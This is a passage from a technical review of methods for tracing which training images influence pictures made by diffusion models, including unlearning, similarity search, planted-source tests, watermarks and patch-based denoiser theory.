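$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} F^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(\hat{x}, \theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much each parameter matters to the rest of the training data. Dividing by it protects the parameters that other images need. The score of a training image is the rise in its own loss:

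$$\tau_i = L(x_i, \theta_{\text{unlearned}}) - L(x_i, \theta).$$

When the researchers left out the protection, the images that the method selected had no more effect on the picture than randomly chosen ones. They got the best results by changing only the parameters that connect the words of a prompt to the picture.

When the model unlearns the generated picture by one small step, a training image's loss rises by approximately $\frac{\alpha}{N}\, g_i^\top F^{-1} g_{\hat{x}}$, where $g_{\hat{x}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the generated picture. This is the influence formula with $F$ in place of the Hessian, and it gives the same value whichever of the two images the model unlearns. Unlearning the generated picture therefore estimates the effect of removing a single training image, under similar assumptions. Its advantage is that the researchers measure each training image's loss after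 the update instead of predicting it from a gradient. They can also unlearn only part of a picture. For a generated street scene, they separately unlearned the regions around a stop sign and a motorcycle, and got different training images for each.

In the retraining test, the method did slightly better than D-TRAK, measured by the loss on the original picture, but the margin was too small to be meaningful. Removing 4,000 images chosen by D-TRAK changed the pictures more in pixels than removing 4,000 chosen by the method (0.078 against 0.061).

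### A version fast enough to use

Unlearning one generated picture and checking every training image took 2.28 hours on a data-centre GPU, while generating the picture took 21.5 seconds. Companies charge roughly 5 to 10 cents per picture, so attributing one would cost far more than it sells for.

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) trained an embedding to imitate the slow method. The researchers first improved the slow method with a better approximation of $F$. They then used it to rank the 10,000 most similar-looking training images for each of 5,000 generated pictures. Next, they trained a small network, on top of standard image and text embeddings, to place each picture close to the training images ranked highly for it. A similarity search can then find influential images in 18.7 milliseconds, about 440,000 times faster than the slow method.

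They checked the results by retraining, on the same 110 pictures as before. The loss figures below are in thousandths.

| Method | Time per picture | Rise in loss, 500 images removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | CLIP similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| DINO similarity search | 11.6 ms | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
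| Unlearning (2024) | 2.28 h | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.64 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Fast embedding | 18.7 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.61 |

The fast embedding kept most of the slow method's accuracy and beat the ordinary DINO search, though its advantage was clearer in the loss than in the generated images. But it learned only to rank training images by influence. It returns a most influential image for every picture, whether that image mattered a lot or hardly at all. It can't show whether influence was concentrated in a few images or spread over thousands, which is often what people most need to know after attribution decay.

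The researchers also trained a fast version for Stable Diffusion, which was too expensive for them to retrain. For each picture, the slow method ranked 100,000 candidates from a collection of 400 million, and the researchers measured how well the fast version reproduced the ranking. This shows that the fast version imitates the slow method, but it does not show that either is right about Stable Diffusion. Image embeddings had been the better starting point on the smaller model, but on Stable Diffusion the fast version imitated the slow method well only with text embeddings. This suggests that the slow method's scores there partly follow the wording of captions, which is a reason to doubt them.

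### Mirrored unlearning

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) kept the reversal and changed almost everything else. While it raises the loss on the generated picture, it goes on training the model on the original collection, so that the model doesn't forget unrelated things. It stops when the model handles the picture nearly as badly as an untrained network would. The score then measures the relative change in a training image's loss, from $L_1$ before unlearning to $L_2$ after:

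$$a_i = \text{average of } \frac{L_2 - L_1}{|L_2| + |L_1|}.$$

A rise of 0.1 therefore counts for more if the loss started at 0.1 than if it started at 0.5. Both losses must be computed with the same added noise, because random differences between noise samples would otherwise hide the small effect of unlearning. When the researchers used different noise for the two losses, accuracy on captioned photographs fell by 19%.

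They tested it with the batch removals described earlier. The figures below give the chance that a picture changed more after removing a batch the method chose than after removing a random one, averaged over four similarity measures. A method no better than random choice would score 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench (paintings) | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored unlearning | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
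| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CLIP similarity search | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning (2024) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Mirrored unlearning performed best on all three collections, though it only narrowly beat a simple CLIP search on captioned photographs. The CLIP search did better when the researchers measured the change with CLIP.

The last row is the most troubling because the 2024 method was among the best in its own retraining test and close to useless here. The new study used a different network design and diffusion variant, and its researchers tuned the 2024 method's settings only on CIFAR-10. They suggested that the method's settings are hard to get right. Whatever the cause, good results on one model are weak evidence that a method will work on another. Nobody has run a retraining test of this kind on a commercial generator.

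The methods also disagreed about which images mattered, and almost no two shared more than 35% of their top-ranked images. Some of that disagreement is error, but redundancy could also produce it. If a picture has many interchangeable sources, two methods could pick different sets that both matter. Combining the rankings raised the score on captioned photographs from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowered it on CIFAR-10. The mirrored-unlearning study cautions that unlearning an output doesn't establish that a training image caused it. The link is a correlation that earlier researchers observed in experiments.

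### Removing a whole group

All these methods score images one at a time. GUDA, by Murata and colleagues, estimates what would happen without a whole class of object or artistic style. It goes back to the direct approach and unlearns the training data instead of the output, which is practical because there are far fewer groups than images. The researchers make one altered model per group and can then reuse it for every picture. A group's score for a picture $\hat{x}$ is

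$$\text{ELBO}(\hat{x}; \theta) - \text{ELBO}(\hat{x}; \theta_{-k}),$$

where $\theta_{-k}$ are the parameters after unlearning group $k$. The ELBO is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a picture, and it can be computed from the errors in predicted noise. As Murata and colleagues put it in a summary for lay readers, a group probably had a strong influence if the picture becomes much harder to explain without it.

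To unlearn a group, the researchers add noise to its images and train the model to turn the noisy images into similar images from the rest of the collection. A text-to-image model that never saw a style would never have seen prompts describing it either, so they also had to decide how the model should respond to such a prompt. They had it keep the subject and draw it in another style, chosen at random but with a preference for similar styles. The estimate depends partly on this decision.

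On CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues retrained a model without each of the ten classes in turn to find which class's removal mattered most for each of 2,048 generated pictures. GUDA identified the same class as retraining for 73% of the pictures and took about two hours in total, compared with 208 for retraining. Summing the Diffusion Attribution Score over each class matched retraining for 72% but took 35 hours. The CLIP search matched it for 66%, and TRAK for 12%, which is close to chance. On these well-separated classes, then, the Diffusion Attribution Score was almost as accurate as GUDA despite their objection to summing single-image scores, and GUDA's clearer advantage was speed.

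Artistic styles were harder. For 320 pictures and 16 styles, GUDA agreed with the reference models on the top style 46% of the time, compared with 34% for the CLIP search and 5% for the 2024 unlearning method, which is slightly below chance. The reference models were versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 59 of 60 styles, so here too the removal applies only to the fine-tuning data. A picture's style could come from Stable Diffusion's original training, which this test would not detect. Similar styles can also be redundant, so the effect of removing one may be small even when it is estimated perfectly.

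### How an image contributed

A single score can't show whether a training image supplied a picture's subject or its style, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues compare the network's internal activity for one factor at a time. They take a half-finished, noisy picture and run one step of the model twice, once with the real prompt and once with a single factor changed, for instance "blue" instead of "red". The picture is the same both times, so the difference in internal activity reflects that factor. They record how strong the difference is and how its direction changes over successive steps, which gives a trajectory for the factor. They do the same for every training image and rank the images by how well their trajectories match the picture's.

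The comparison has the same form as TRAK's formula, with trajectories in place of gradients, but it describes a different kind of removal. The researchers proved that their scores determine the effect of deleting a trajectory from the comparison set, which they distinguish from deleting the image and retraining the model.

In their clearest test, they asked a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles to generate a red triangle. The shape should be attributed to the blue triangles and the colour to the red circles, so no single ranking of the training images can be correct for both. Of the ten images their method ranked highest, 92% were correct for shape and 94% for colour. The shape figures for other methods were 37% for the Diffusion Attribution Score, 34% for TRAK and 1% for D-TRAK.

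This test counted an image as correct if it had the right shape or colour, so a blue triangle from which the model learned nothing would count as much as one from which it learned what a triangle is. The result shows that the method can distinguish shape from colour inside the network, which attribution by feature requires, but not that the top-ranked triangles were the ones the model learned from.

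## Finding sources by visual similarity, and testing it with planted sources

Artists and journalists rarely have access to a generator's parameters, let alone the means to retrain it. They can still run a similarity search, which needs only the generated image and a set of training images to compare it with.

A program can compute the collection's embeddings once and store them in an index, so it only has to embed each new picture before searching. The search returns the nearest matches even if nothing in the collection looks much like the picture.

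The order of the results depends on which kind of resemblance the network measures. CLIP was trained on images and their captions, so its embeddings tend to be close for images that the same words would describe. DINO was trained by comparing altered versions of one image, such as different crops and colours, so its embeddings tend to reflect the shapes and parts that those versions share. For a generated watercolour of a red barn, CLIP might rank other watercolours of barns highest, while DINO might rank a photograph of a barn with the same roof highest.

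The same problem arises in music. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) points out that a similarity search depends entirely on how the embedding network represents the music. *ARIA* (2026), which splits attribution into several musical aspects, found that different networks emphasize different aspects.

### Stable Attribution

In February 2023, a website called Stable Attribution offered this kind of search to the public. Users uploaded a picture, and the site looked for the most similar images in Stable Diffusion's training data. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, described Stable Attribution as an attempt to identify the source images of an AI-generated picture. Getty Images was suing Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, at the time.

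Stable Attribution computed similarity, though it claimed to find sources. A search like this would return matches even for a photograph from the user's own camera. Wang, Efros and colleagues still cited the site among "good initial attempts" at the problem, and built a test to measure how well similarity searches find a known source.

### Planting a source

Nobody knows the true sources of an ordinary generated picture, so there is normally no answer to check a search against. Wang, Efros and colleagues created one by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on an image of their choice. They called the test Attribution by Customization. For a photograph of a cat, it works like this:

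1. Fine-tune the model on the photograph with the caption "V* cat", where "V*" is an invented word that the model learns to associate with this cat.
2. Generate pictures from prompts that contain the invented word, such as a watercolour of "V* cat".
3. Mix the photograph with a million random images from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web.
4. Search the mixture for the images most similar to each generated picture, and check whether the planted photograph is near the top.

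Fine-tuning each model took about six minutes, so the researchers could repeat the test many times. They made more than 18,000 models and over four million pictures. They fine-tuned each of 6,930 models on one photograph of an object, and each of 11,362 on a small set of artworks, usually seven or eight, in one style or by one artist.

The main measure is the share of planted images that appear in the top ten results. Random guessing would score about 0.001%. The researchers also tuned each network by adding a simple layer that moved generated pictures closer to their own planted images and further from those of other pictures. The percentages below are averages over four groups of test pictures for objects and four for styles.

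| Network | What it learned to do | Objects | Objects, after tuning | Styles | Styles, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Match altered versions of an image | 55 | 60 | 20 | 23 |
| ViT | Name the object in a photograph | 50 | 57 | 23 | 24 |
| MoCo | Match altered versions of an image | 49 | 54 | 19 | 22 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 34 | 46 | 20 | 28 |
| SSCD | Detect copies | 33 | 35 | 17 | 17 |
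| ALADIN | Compare artistic styles | 19 | 24 | 18 | 23 |

All the networks did far better than chance, but even the best one missed four in ten planted objects after tuning, and most of the planted artworks. The style scores slightly understate how well the networks did, because some sets contained more than ten images and could not fit entirely in the top ten. The specialist networks did surprisingly poorly. The style network was worse at finding styles than three of the general-purpose networks, and the copy detector performed poorly because the generated pictures often differed a lot from the planted ones.

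DINO's lead on objects may not carry over to other collections. DINO, ViT and MoCo were all trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs and the source of the planted objects. Wang, Efros and colleagues thought this partly explained why those three networks did best.

Changing the medium made the planted photograph much harder to find. DINO found it 66% of the time when the prompts asked for the object in a new scene, but only 45% of the time when they asked for it as a tattoo, a watercolour or another kind of art. CLIP's success rate fell from 46% to 22%. The researchers noted that both charcoal drawings and photographs of birds would be reasonable answers for "a charcoal painting of a bird", but the test counts only the planted bird as correct.

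They also tried using Stable Diffusion's internal activity as the embedding, together with captions. This method found only 28% of the objects and 20% of the styles, although one might expect a generator to identify its own sources better than an outside network would.

### What the planted test measures

The model would not have made many of these pictures without the planted image. We can tell by comparing it with the original Stable Diffusion, which was not fine-tuned and never learned what "V* cat" looks like. This makes the test much better evidence than asking people whether the search results look plausible.

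It is also an unusually easy case. The model trained repeatedly on one image, or a handful, just before generating the picture, whereas in ordinary training each image is one among millions. The researchers also removed categories of objects that the fine-tuned models did not reproduce faithfully, which left out cases where an image influenced the model without a visible likeness. The test did not deliberately include substitutes for a planted source, so it does not show how a search would handle three interchangeable barn photographs.

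The test may also be too strict. The model gets the cat's appearance from the planted source, but it learned about bathtubs, sunlight and watercolour from its original training data. The test counts it as a mistake if the search returns a LAION photograph that helped teach the model one of those things. Wang, Efros and colleagues acknowledged that the original training images add this kind of noise to their answers.

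To test whether the results held in less artificial cases, they fine-tuned models on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs. Networks that did well on the original test usually did well with 10 or 100 photographs, but the relationship weakened at 1,000, which is still far fewer than in a commercial training set.

### What tuning teaches a search

A control experiment by Wang, Efros and colleagues suggests that, despite the gains from tuning, the network mostly learns something other than how to recognise influence. They had a program caption real photographs, then generated pictures from the captions with ordinary Stable Diffusion, which they had not fine-tuned on any of these photographs. They paired each picture with the photograph it was based on, tuned CLIP and DINO on the pairs, and compared the results with tuning on an equal number of planted pairs.

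| Network | No tuning | Tuned on described photographs | Tuned on planted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.1% | 35.9% | 36.3% |
| DINO | 37.6% | 39.3% | 40.6% |

Almost all of CLIP's gain, and more than half of DINO's, appeared even when no sources were planted. The networks may mainly have learned to ignore visual differences between generated and real pictures with the same content. That helps to find candidate sources, but it does not show whether a model learned from an image.

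In *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned a search without using known pairs of generated images and their sources. They adjusted the embeddings of generated and real images separately so that the numbers in each embedding varied independently, but kept the adjustments small enough that the two sets of embeddings still lined up. With DINO, their search put 39% of planted images in the top five, compared with 38% for tuning on the correct pairs and 34% for no tuning.

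The method's results varied by network. With CLIP, it reached 26%, compared with 32% for tuning on the correct pairs. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that CLIP may be less suited to matching one kind of picture with another because it was trained on both text and images. They blamed ambiguous training pairs for the weaker results of supervised tuning with DINO.

### Turning similarity into percentages

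A ranked list does not say how much credit each image deserves, so Wang, Efros and colleagues converted similarities into percentages. If $s_i$ is the similarity of training image $i$ to the generated picture and $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity in the collection, the image's share is

$$P_i = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; e^{(s_i - s_{\max})/\tau} - \lambda\big)}{\sum_j \max\!\big(0,\; e^{(s_j - s_{\max})/\tau} - \lambda\big)}.$$

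$\tau$ controls how quickly the share falls as similarity drops, and $\lambda$ is a cut-off below which an image gets no share. The researchers set both by fitting the shares to planted examples.

Suppose three images have similarities of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, with $\tau = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Their shares are about 77%, 23% and 0%. Lowering all three similarities by 0.3 would leave the shares unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between similarities. A picture with no good match in the collection can therefore get the same shares as a near-copy, so anyone who publishes the shares should also publish the similarities.

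### Hidden watermarks

Another way to plant a source is to hide a mark in the training images and look for it in the output. In *ProMark*, Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024) divided training images into groups, such as the works of one artist or photographs of one kind of object. They gave each group its own string of 160 ones and zeros and added it to every image in the group as a faint pattern.

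They then trained a diffusion model on the marked images with an extra term in the training loss. The usual term rewards accurate noise prediction, while the extra one penalises the model if a decoder cannot read the right string from its pictures. To attribute a new picture, the decoder reads a string $\hat{p}$ from it, and the program chooses the group whose string $p_j$ agrees with it in the most places:

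$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_{k=1}^{160} [\hat{p}_k = p_{jk}].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the two digits match and 0 if they don't. Unless it requires a minimum number of matches, this formula always returns some group, just as a similarity search always returns some image.

The marks lower image quality if they are too strong, so Asnani and colleagues mostly used them at 30% strength. The table compares ProMark's accuracy at that strength with the best of five similarity searches.

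| Collection | Groups | ProMark | Best similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images with many near-duplicates | 100 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Scenes, such as kitchens | 10 | 95.1% | 87.4% |
| Paintings by artist | 23 | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| Paintings by style | 28 | 98.1% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet objects | 1,000 | 83.1% | 62.8% |

This comparison gave ProMark an advantage. The test pictures were real images that the researchers had kept out of training. They added the correct group's mark to each one, blurred it with noise, had the model remove the noise, and then read the mark. The mark gave ProMark the correct group, while the similarity searches could use only the picture's appearance. The test shows that the model can preserve or restore a mark, but not that any training image contributed to the picture.

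A better test used 10,000 new pictures from a model that generates images of a requested ImageNet class. The mark matched the requested class 87.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the best similarity search. The method scaled to 65,536 groups of only 24 stock images each. Its accuracy there was 82%, while random guessing would be right about once in 65,000 tries. Pictures could also carry two marks, one for the subject and one for the medium, and the decoder got both right 85% of the time.

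### Does a recovered mark show causation?

Asnani and colleagues argued that ProMark demonstrates causation, whereas similarity searches only approximate it. Unlike resemblance, a recovered mark is strong evidence that the model trained on images with that mark, because a close match on 160 digits is very unlikely to arise by chance.

The picture may not have needed those images. Suppose two photographers each contribute a set of red barn pictures, one with mark A and the other with mark B, and either set is enough to teach the model to draw a barn. The model draws a barn with mark A. If the developer retrained it without the first photographer's pictures, it could draw the same barn with mark B. Under the but-for test, the first photographer's pictures therefore made no difference to anything a viewer can see.

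The mark doesn't prove feature attribution either. It would show where the model learned a barn's shape only if the model learned the mark and the shape from the same images, and nothing forces it to. The model might learn the shape from one set of images and learn to add mark A to barns from another. This is a real possibility in ProMark because an extra loss term trains the model to produce the marks. When the researchers removed that term, accuracy on stock images fell from 100% to 2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 groups. Learning the images' features evidently isn't enough to make the model reproduce the marks.

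To test whether a picture depended on a marked group of training images, researchers could retrain the model without that group and compare the pictures, ignoring the marks. Asnani and colleagues did not run this test, and they considered retraining impractical for image generators. Their method also needs the developer's cooperation. An artist who marks their own paintings can't add a term to someone else's training loss, and the 2% result suggests that the marks would rarely survive without it.

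### Describing features in words and graphs

A similarity score such as 0.82 doesn't show which features two pictures share. In *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those features for pictures of clothes. They used a language model that accepts images to describe each picture in short statements from a fixed vocabulary, for example that a garment has a certain pattern, material or outline. These statements form a knowledge graph, a network that links each image to its attributes. The search then ranks training images by how many attributes they share with the generated picture.

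With the fixed vocabulary, the model produced about eight statements per image, compared with three or four without it. These statements are easier to dispute than an embedding score, because anyone can look at the two pictures and check, for example, whether both garments are striped.

Aivalis and colleagues tested the graph search by removing the images it chose, retraining a small generator, and making the pictures again. Over ten experiments, the average similarity score of the pictures fell from 0.534 to 0.500. Removing images chosen by an ordinary embedding search lowered it to 0.498. They took this as a sign that the graph search works about as well as the embedding search at finding influential images. But removing random images also changes pictures, and they didn't report results for that comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether either search found influential images.

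They also applied the method to style, using pairs of ordinary images and versions in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. They listed the attributes that appeared only in the stylised versions. Of 1,519 such attributes, all but 40 also appeared in frames from ten Ghibli films. The matches were spread fairly evenly, with each film accounting for between 9% and 11% of them.

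This is good evidence that the pictures look like Ghibli films in ways that people can name, but weaker evidence that the generator learned the style from those films. Attributes such as soft lighting or a painted background could match many other animated films, and Aivalis and colleagues did not compare against another studio's work. The generator could also have learned the style from fan art.

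In a later method, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026), in *FrED*, combined embeddings with a graph of art history. The graph records facts such as an artist's movement, teachers and influences, which the researchers collected from WikiArt, Wikipedia and a related database. A training image's score is

$$\alpha_j = S_j \left(1 + \frac{W}{k + R_j}\right),$$

where $S_j$ is its score from embeddings, $R_j$ is its rank in the graph, and $W$ and $k$ set the size of the boost. The graph can move an image up the list, but an image with no historical record keeps its embedding score.

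The researchers checked FrED against retrained models using the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On a generator fine-tuned on paintings in two styles, a CLIP search scored 0.09 and FrED scored 0.21. The Diffusion Attribution Score, which needs access to the model, reached 0.32. In this test, similarity predicted the effect of removing images, but only weakly. FrED's improvement over CLIP can't be credited to the graph alone, because the method also used a larger embedding network and exaggerated the differences between high and low similarities.

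FrED also gives less weight to images with many lookalikes in the collection. That makes sense for predicting the effect of removing an image, since its lookalikes can replace it. But if the same weights were used to divide credit, each of the three barn photographers would get less because the other two had taken similar photos.

### Interpreting a close match

People can check whether a search finds things that look or sound alike. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, used audio embeddings to find pieces similar to a music generator's output, so that users could avoid accidentally copying existing artists. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) reviews research on this approach and reports that similarity rankings from audio embeddings largely agreed with human listeners' judgments. That agreement is evidence that the search measures resemblance, but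 it can't confirm influence, because listeners can't hear which recordings a model learned from.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that lists related training passages for each piece of text it writes. The program finds these passages by converting the text into an embedding and retrieving the passages nearest to it. The researchers call the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account." They make a stronger claim for another feature, which shows how much each internal concept contributed to a word. The model computes its words from those concepts, so the contributions can be calculated exactly, but it doesn't use the retrieved passages to write.

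A close visual match is a good reason to investigate further. Searching for such matches gives an artist or investigator a short list of candidates from a collection too large to inspect by hand. Some may be true sources, but judging by Dai and Gifford's false-attribution rate, the top match in a large collection rarely passes a removal test.

To judge a match, the investigator could run the same search on a similar collection that the generator never trained on. If the best match in the training data scores 0.82 and the best match elsewhere scores 0.81, the resemblance is no evidence that the training image was the source. If the scores are 0.98 and 0.70, coincidence is much less likely. It also helps to repeat the search for several unrelated generated images and compare the results. *ARIA* found that some attribution methods for music returned almost the same tracks whatever the output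 was, so a high rank for any of those tracks means little.

Similarity is most persuasive for near-copies. A picture that reproduces the exact arrangement of a known photograph, down to its accidental details, almost certainly derives from that photograph or a copy of it. When Wang, Efros and colleagues ran their tuned search on pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised, the matching training images scored high and scores dropped sharply for the rest. But the search often found several versions of the same image in the training data, and similarity could not show which one the model had learned from.

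## How parts of training images enter a generated image

Showing that a feature passed from a training image into the output requires looking at how the model computes the picture, because a similarity search only compares finished pictures. If a pixel's value is a sum, and one term of the sum comes from a particular training image, then that image supplied part of the pixel rather than merely resembling the output.

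A trained network contains parameters and no images, so it doesn't provide such a sum. But researchers have found formulas whose output comes close to what some real diffusion models generate. These formulas build images directly from training images, so every pixel can be traced to specific training images.

### The ideal denoiser

At each step of generation, a diffusion model estimates the noise in a noisy image. This is equivalent to estimating the clean image underneath, because either one can be calculated from the other and the noisy image. The ideal denoiser is the function whose estimates give the lowest possible training loss.

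To derive it, divide the noisy image $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$. The result, $y$, is a clean image plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$:

$$y = x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}.$$

During training, $x_0$ is equally likely to be any of the $N$ training images. The noise follows a bell curve, so the probability of getting $y$ from image $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}$, which falls as $y$ gets farther from $x_i$. Dividing this by its sum over all $N$ images gives the probability that $y$ came from $x_i$.

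The guess with the lowest average squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. (If the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the best guess is 5.) The ideal denoiser is therefore a weighted average of the training images:

$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}}.$$

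More noise spreads the weight more evenly across the training images. Suppose the squared distances from $y$ to two training images differ by 10. When $\sigma_t^2$ is 100, the more distant image has 95% as much weight as the closer one. When $\sigma_t^2$ is 1, it has 0.7% as much, and when $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.1, it has practically none.

Generation therefore starts from a blurry average of the whole collection and ends at a single image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the process as a feedback loop. The closer the noisy image is to a training image, the more weight that training image gets, which moves the noisy image closer still. Eventually one training image has all the weight, and the output is a copy of it.

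A model that reached the lowest possible training loss could thus only reproduce its training images. Anything new in a generated image appears because the network does not reach that minimum.

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured where this failure occurs by comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ideal denoiser for the same images. The networks nearly matched the ideal denoiser at very low and very high noise levels, but differed from it substantially in between. Networks with very different designs also made similar errors, which suggests a common cause.

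### Generating from patches

Kamb and Ganguli attributed the errors to two properties of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Such a network computes each pixel from a limited neighbourhood around it, and applies the same rules at every location. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser possible under these two limits. It is again a weighted average, but now each pixel $p$ has its own weights, and they belong to small patches of training images instead of whole images:

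$$\hat{x}(p) = \sum_{u} w_u\,u_0, \qquad w_u = \frac{e^{-\|y_p-u\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}}{\sum_{v} e^{-\|y_p-v\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $y_p$ is the patch of the noisy image around $p$, $u$ and $v$ run over all patches of that size in the training images, and $u_0$ is the value of the middle pixel of $u$. One version of the theory allows patches from anywhere in a training image, while another allows only patches from the same location as $p$.

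The feedback loop still operates, but separately in different parts of the picture, so opposite corners can settle on patches from different photographs. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They proved that if the process settles, each pixel of the finished picture equals the middle pixel of the training patch closest to the patch surrounding that pixel.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can generate only those two. With patches of 3×3 pixels, the local version can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3×3 square around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

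Patches are large early in generation and shrink to less than about five pixels across near the end. When they are that small, one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. This explains why models trained on small pictures of clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of fault in generated images. The theory predicted the same mistakes from the same starting noise.

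Niedoba and colleagues independently developed a similar method. Using images 32 pixels wide, they measured how strongly each output pixel of a network depended on each input pixel. Half of this sensitivity lay within a 13×13 square around the output pixel at a high noise level, and within a 3×3 square at a low one. Their method matches patches only with training patches from the same location and averages the results where patches overlap. Matching by location helps with faces, because eyes and mouths tend to appear in the same places.

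The cause of this local behaviour is in dispute. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it comes from the training images, in which nearby pixels tend to vary together, and not from the convolutional design. They found a similar pattern in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutional layers. Their explanation would also cover the local behaviour that Niedoba and colleagues saw in transformers, a type of network without built-in neighbourhoods. If it is right, removing training images could change the size and shape of the patches as well as which patches are available.

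### How closely the theory predicts real models

Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the resulting pictures. They measured agreement with $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and can fall below 0 for a very poor one. For two types of convolutional network and four collections of small pictures, the median $r^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula required no training, but they set its patch sizes by measuring the networks.

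The theory fit less closely for a network with self-attention, which allows distant parts of a picture to influence each other. On CIFAR-10, its predictions matched the network's images with a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The network often seemed to produce a recognisable object where the theory predicted a less coherent mosaic. Most modern image generators use attention, so this result is more relevant to them than the higher scores.

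Later tests were less favourable. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) compared the main patch methods under the same conditions, using 1,000 starting points on CIFAR-10 to measure how well each method predicted the images of one diffusion model.

| Method | $r^2$ (higher = closer) | Average squared error (lower = closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.14 | 0.179 |
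| Patches from any location (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.66 | 0.061 |
| Flexible patches from the same location | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| Patches based on pixel correlations | 0.69 | 0.043 |
| Flexible patches, tuned to match a network | 0.76 | 0.037 |
| Wiener filter, which uses no patches | 0.72 | 0.055 |
| A second diffusion model | 0.93 | 0.015 |

Even the best patch method matched the model much less closely than a second diffusion model did. Its images had the right overall structure but poor fine detail, and their parts often didn't fit together.

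In *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got an $r^2$ of only 0.41 for Kamb and Ganguli's method on CIFAR-10. They had removed self-attention from the network, so attention can't explain the low score. The method depends on estimating the right patch sizes for each network, which may explain some of the difference between studies.

Shang and colleagues also ran the first tests of such formulas on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. The $r^2$ of their best method ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. Some versions of the formula produced collages of patches, such as pictures of a fish that also contained human hands from training photographs. All these tests used images no larger than 64×64 pixels, and none used written prompts.

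The Wiener filter's score is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that models assemble pictures from patches. The filter uses only the average training image and how pixels vary together, yet its $r^2$ was higher than that of every earlier patch method in the table. The flexible patches did better on squared error, so the evidence is mixed. A patch formula traces a pixel to a few training patches, whereas the Wiener filter attributes it to the whole collection. A formula that predicts the output well therefore doesn't show that its sources are the ones the network learned from. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) calls the mosaic a "potential mechanism".

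### One formula, two answers

Even if a patch formula described a model perfectly, its sources would not settle the but-for question. Take one pixel at one step of generation, and suppose that only three training patches have any weight:

| Patch | Brightness of middle pixel | Weight | Brightness supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| A′, a near-duplicate of A | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

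The output is 9, of which A supplies 4.5. Without A, the other two weights rescale to add up to 1, so A′ gets 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and B gets about 0.18. The output is then about 8.18, so the but-for effect of A is only about 0.82.

In general, patch $i$ supplies $w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is now the brightness of its middle pixel, while removing it lowers the output by

$$\hat{x} - \hat{x}_{-i} = \frac{w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x})}{1 - w_i}.$$

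A patch's but-for effect depends on how much the patch differs from the output, so a patch with a large weight can have a small effect if the other patches are similar to it. Conversely, B supplies no brightness, but removing it raises the output from 9 to 10, a bigger change than removing A causes.

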